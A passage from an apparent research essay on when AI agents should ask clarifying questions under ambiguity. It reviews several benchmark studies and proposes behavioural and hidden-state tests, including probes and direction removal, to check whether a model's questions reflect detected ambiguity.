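A model can also ask at the right moment and still fail. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous steps in total. One question refers to a city among the top three for beer festivals, which could be Munich in a world ranking or Harbin in a Chinese one. An agent that picks the wrong city may answer every later step about the wrong place. A simulated user supplies a clue if the agent asks a question that addresses the ambiguity.

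The agents worked once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that warned them about ambiguity and told them to ask when necessary. Across ten models, the warning raised the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity from 45.3 to 64.9, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's F1 rose by 20 points while its accuracy fell slightly.

F1 here measures decisions about asking, not the word overlap that it measured for CIGAsk. Let $TP$ be the number of ambiguous steps at which the agent asked about the right thing, $FN$ the number of ambiguous steps at which it didn't, and $FP$ the number of clear steps at which it asked needlessly. Then

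$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision falls when the agent asks needlessly, and recall falls when it misses an ambiguity. An agent that catches 50 of 100 ambiguous steps and also asks at 10 clear ones has a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 62.5 out of 100.

F1 gives no credit for staying quiet at a clear step, so an agent can score well by always asking. If half the steps are ambiguous, an agent that asks at every step, and asks about the right thing at the ambiguous ones, scores 67, which is higher than the average with the warning. The agents in this study weren't asking at every step, since their accuracy in deciding whether to ask also rose, from an average of 59% to 69%.

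The small gain in final answers is roughly what one should expect. With either prompt, about 90% of the agents' questions addressed the ambiguity, so the F1 scores imply that recall rose from about 30% to about 50%, which still left half the ambiguous steps missed. The agents passed 93% of ambiguous steps when they searched and then asked, and about 54% when they guessed. The rise in recall therefore increases the chance of passing an ambiguous step from about 66% to 74%.

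A typical question has two ambiguous steps, so the warning raises the chance of passing both from about 43% to 54%. The rest of the search is hard too, since the five models that Tao and colleagues tested got an average of only 63% right on versions without ambiguity. Multiplying the chance of passing both steps by 63% gives about 27% without the warning and 34% with it, close to the actual results. The rates come from different groups of models, so the close match is partly luck.

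Agents that didn't ask the user did no better when they searched more. Those that searched more than three times at an ambiguous step passed 52% of the time, compared with 57% for those that guessed after fewer searches. Tao and colleagues think many of the agents that searched more had already seen several candidates but failed to ask the user. The steps that prompted more searching may also have been harder.

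Weaker models have trouble even after the user replies. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two small models on PACIFIC, the set of financial questions that CIGAsk also used. Before training, the models asked for clarification on almost none of the ambiguous questions; afterwards, they asked on 68% and 71%. But when they asked, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey mainly blame the models' handling of the reply. However, some of the models' questions may have asked about the wrong thing, and the simulated user answered those only with "irrelevant", so the low scores may reflect bad questions as well as poor use of good replies.

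### Checking behaviour

A better test would check both what a model does and its hidden states. The test proposed below uses the shared folder as its example.

The test starts with minimal pairs of equal length. The simplest way to match length is to keep the request the same and change the folder. In one folder, both readings of "Delete the old reports" cover the same files. In the other, the file names are the same but the dates are different, so the readings differ on six files. After listing the files, the assistant should ask for clarification only in the second folder. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks, uses the same principle. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous only when there are several cups.

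Other pairs should change the wording but not the length. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) made its ambiguous instructions by replacing an exact quantity with a phrase like "a few red blocks" and leaving the rest unchanged. A third set should pair a long ambiguous request with a short clear one, so that a model relying on length asks about the clear one.

The score is the rate at which the model asks about the ambiguous instruction in each pair minus the rate for the clear one. A model that always asks or never asks scores zero. A model that decides whether to ask by the instruction's length scores about zero on the matched pairs and below zero on the reversed ones. With 200 pairs, a difference of 10 points is at least about twice its standard error, so a test this size could detect a modest preference.

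The next check uses ambiguous wording with one dominant reading. Suppose the employee wrote yesterday, "We're clearing out everything from before last year", and today types "Delete the old reports". If the date reading is now 95% likely and a mistake would waste ten minutes, the assistant should act under the earlier decision rule. If the deletion is permanent and a mistake would waste 1,000 minutes, it should ask. The assistant may be reacting to the word "old" if it asks in both cases, or ignoring the stakes if it asks in neither.

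Researchers can't get that 95% from the wording. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), a study of people building with blocks, found no strong correlation between ambiguous language and clarifying questions. Asking the people who wrote the requests what they meant would be better. The set should also include requests with many acceptable answers, such as "Show me any report from 2019", because *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) points out that several valid answers make a query ambiguous only if they conflict.

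Finally, researchers should vary the user's reply. They would make two copies of the conversation, each ending with the assistant's question, answer "the ones from before last year" in one and "the drafts with newer versions" in the other, and compare which files the assistant deletes. The assistant passes only if it deletes the right files in both copies. An assistant that always deletes by date gets half the copies right but passes no pairs. A third copy could receive only "No, not those", as people often replied in Ask2Decide. The assistant should then ask again or leave the files alone.

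### Checking the hidden states

A model could pass all of these checks by using a cue the researchers overlooked. They can examine the model's internals to test whether a signal for ambiguity accounts for its questions.

Researchers would train a probe on half of the matched pairs, reading a single token after the assistant has listed the files but before it responds. The prompt should not mention ambiguity. The probe must also work on the other pairs, which use different wording and kinds of files. It should give a negative result on requests that are hard but clear, such as one for a file that someone has moved. Otherwise, it may be detecting uncertainty in general.

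If the model uses this signal, it should ask more often when the signal is stronger, even among requests that are all ambiguous and equally long. A test that only compared ambiguous requests with clear ones would have the same confounds as probes.

The next step is to remove the signal. If $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is its direction, scaled to length 1, researchers replace each hidden state with

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}.$$

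*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model to study an unwanted type of response. In two splits of the data, the number of these responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23. The proposed test needs the same comparison with a random direction. After the removal, the assistant should also still complete clear requests and ask for a missing password. If it stops asking questions altogether, the direction probably controls questions in general.

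This check requires a model that asks for clarification fairly often. If a model asks for clarification on 1% of ambiguous requests, removing the signal can hardly lower that rate, so researchers should use an open model that has been trained to ask.

The remaining check is whether both readings stay available until the user replies. A tester can take the log-odds measure for timing a choice of reading just before and just after the assistant's question, comparing two commands that each delete a file covered by only one reading. If the command for the date reading is thousands of times more likely at both points, the assistant has probably chosen already and is asking as a formality. Swapped replies can't settle this alone, because the reply names a reading and the assistant could recover it from those words even if it had already dropped that reading. Probes trained on clear versions of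 each reading would provide a second measurement.

### What different results would mean

No single check identifies the reason for a question, but some combinations would narrow it down.

| Behaviour | Hidden states | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks equally often about both members of a pair | Any result | Asking is a habit, or follows the type of task |
| Asks even when context settles the meaning and little is at stake | The signal responds to the word "old" in either context | The model reacts to wording |
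| Asks when the readings matter and follows either reply | The signal predicts asking, and removing it stops those questions | The model asks because it registers the ambiguity |
| Asks when the readings matter and follows either reply | The signal doesn't predict asking, and removing it changes nothing | The model relies on something the probe didn't find |
| Asks when the readings matter but ignores the reply | One reading is far ahead before the reply | The model had already committed |
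| Rarely asks | The signal separates ambiguous from clear requests | The model registers the ambiguity but answers anyway |
| Rarely asks | No signal separates them | The model may not notice the ambiguity |

The last row is the least certain because a probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. A useful follow-up is to tell that model to ask when a request is unclear. If it then asks about the right members of the pairs, it can detect the ambiguity when prompted, even if it doesn't by default.

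### What limits the internal checks

Outside researchers can run the behavioural checks on any model, but the internal checks require the model's weights. Only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, can run them on GPT-6.1 Sol, the best performer in Ask2Decide. Results from a small open model may not apply to GPT-6.1 Sol.

Steering and removal can also miss a real signal. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) steered three models that answer questions about images, including ambiguous questions such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. On one dataset, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3% of ambiguous inputs with steering alone, 44% with a prompt alone and 92% with both. A researcher who had tried only steering might have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

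The combination also made the models ask questions or list several answers on 66.3% of clear inputs, averaged over all models and datasets. Riedler and colleagues reduced this to 17.0% by using a probe to determine whether to steer towards such responses or away from them, but the rate on ambiguous inputs also fell, from 86.4% to 73.6%. The probe took the hidden states of Qwen3-VL as input and controlled the steering of all three models. The result therefore shows that the probe's output is useful for deciding when to ask, but not that each model uses such a signal itself.

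A signal's effect can depend on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (2026) steered a model of the same family towards abstaining on questions about videos. On control questions, abstention rose from 11% to 54% under a prompt with extra guidance, but only from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt. The signal was present under both prompts, and the paper reports that this pattern differed between model families. Researchers should therefore run the internal and behavioural checks under the same set of several prompts. If removing the signal stops the model from asking for clarification under one prompt but not another, the explanation holds only for the first prompt.
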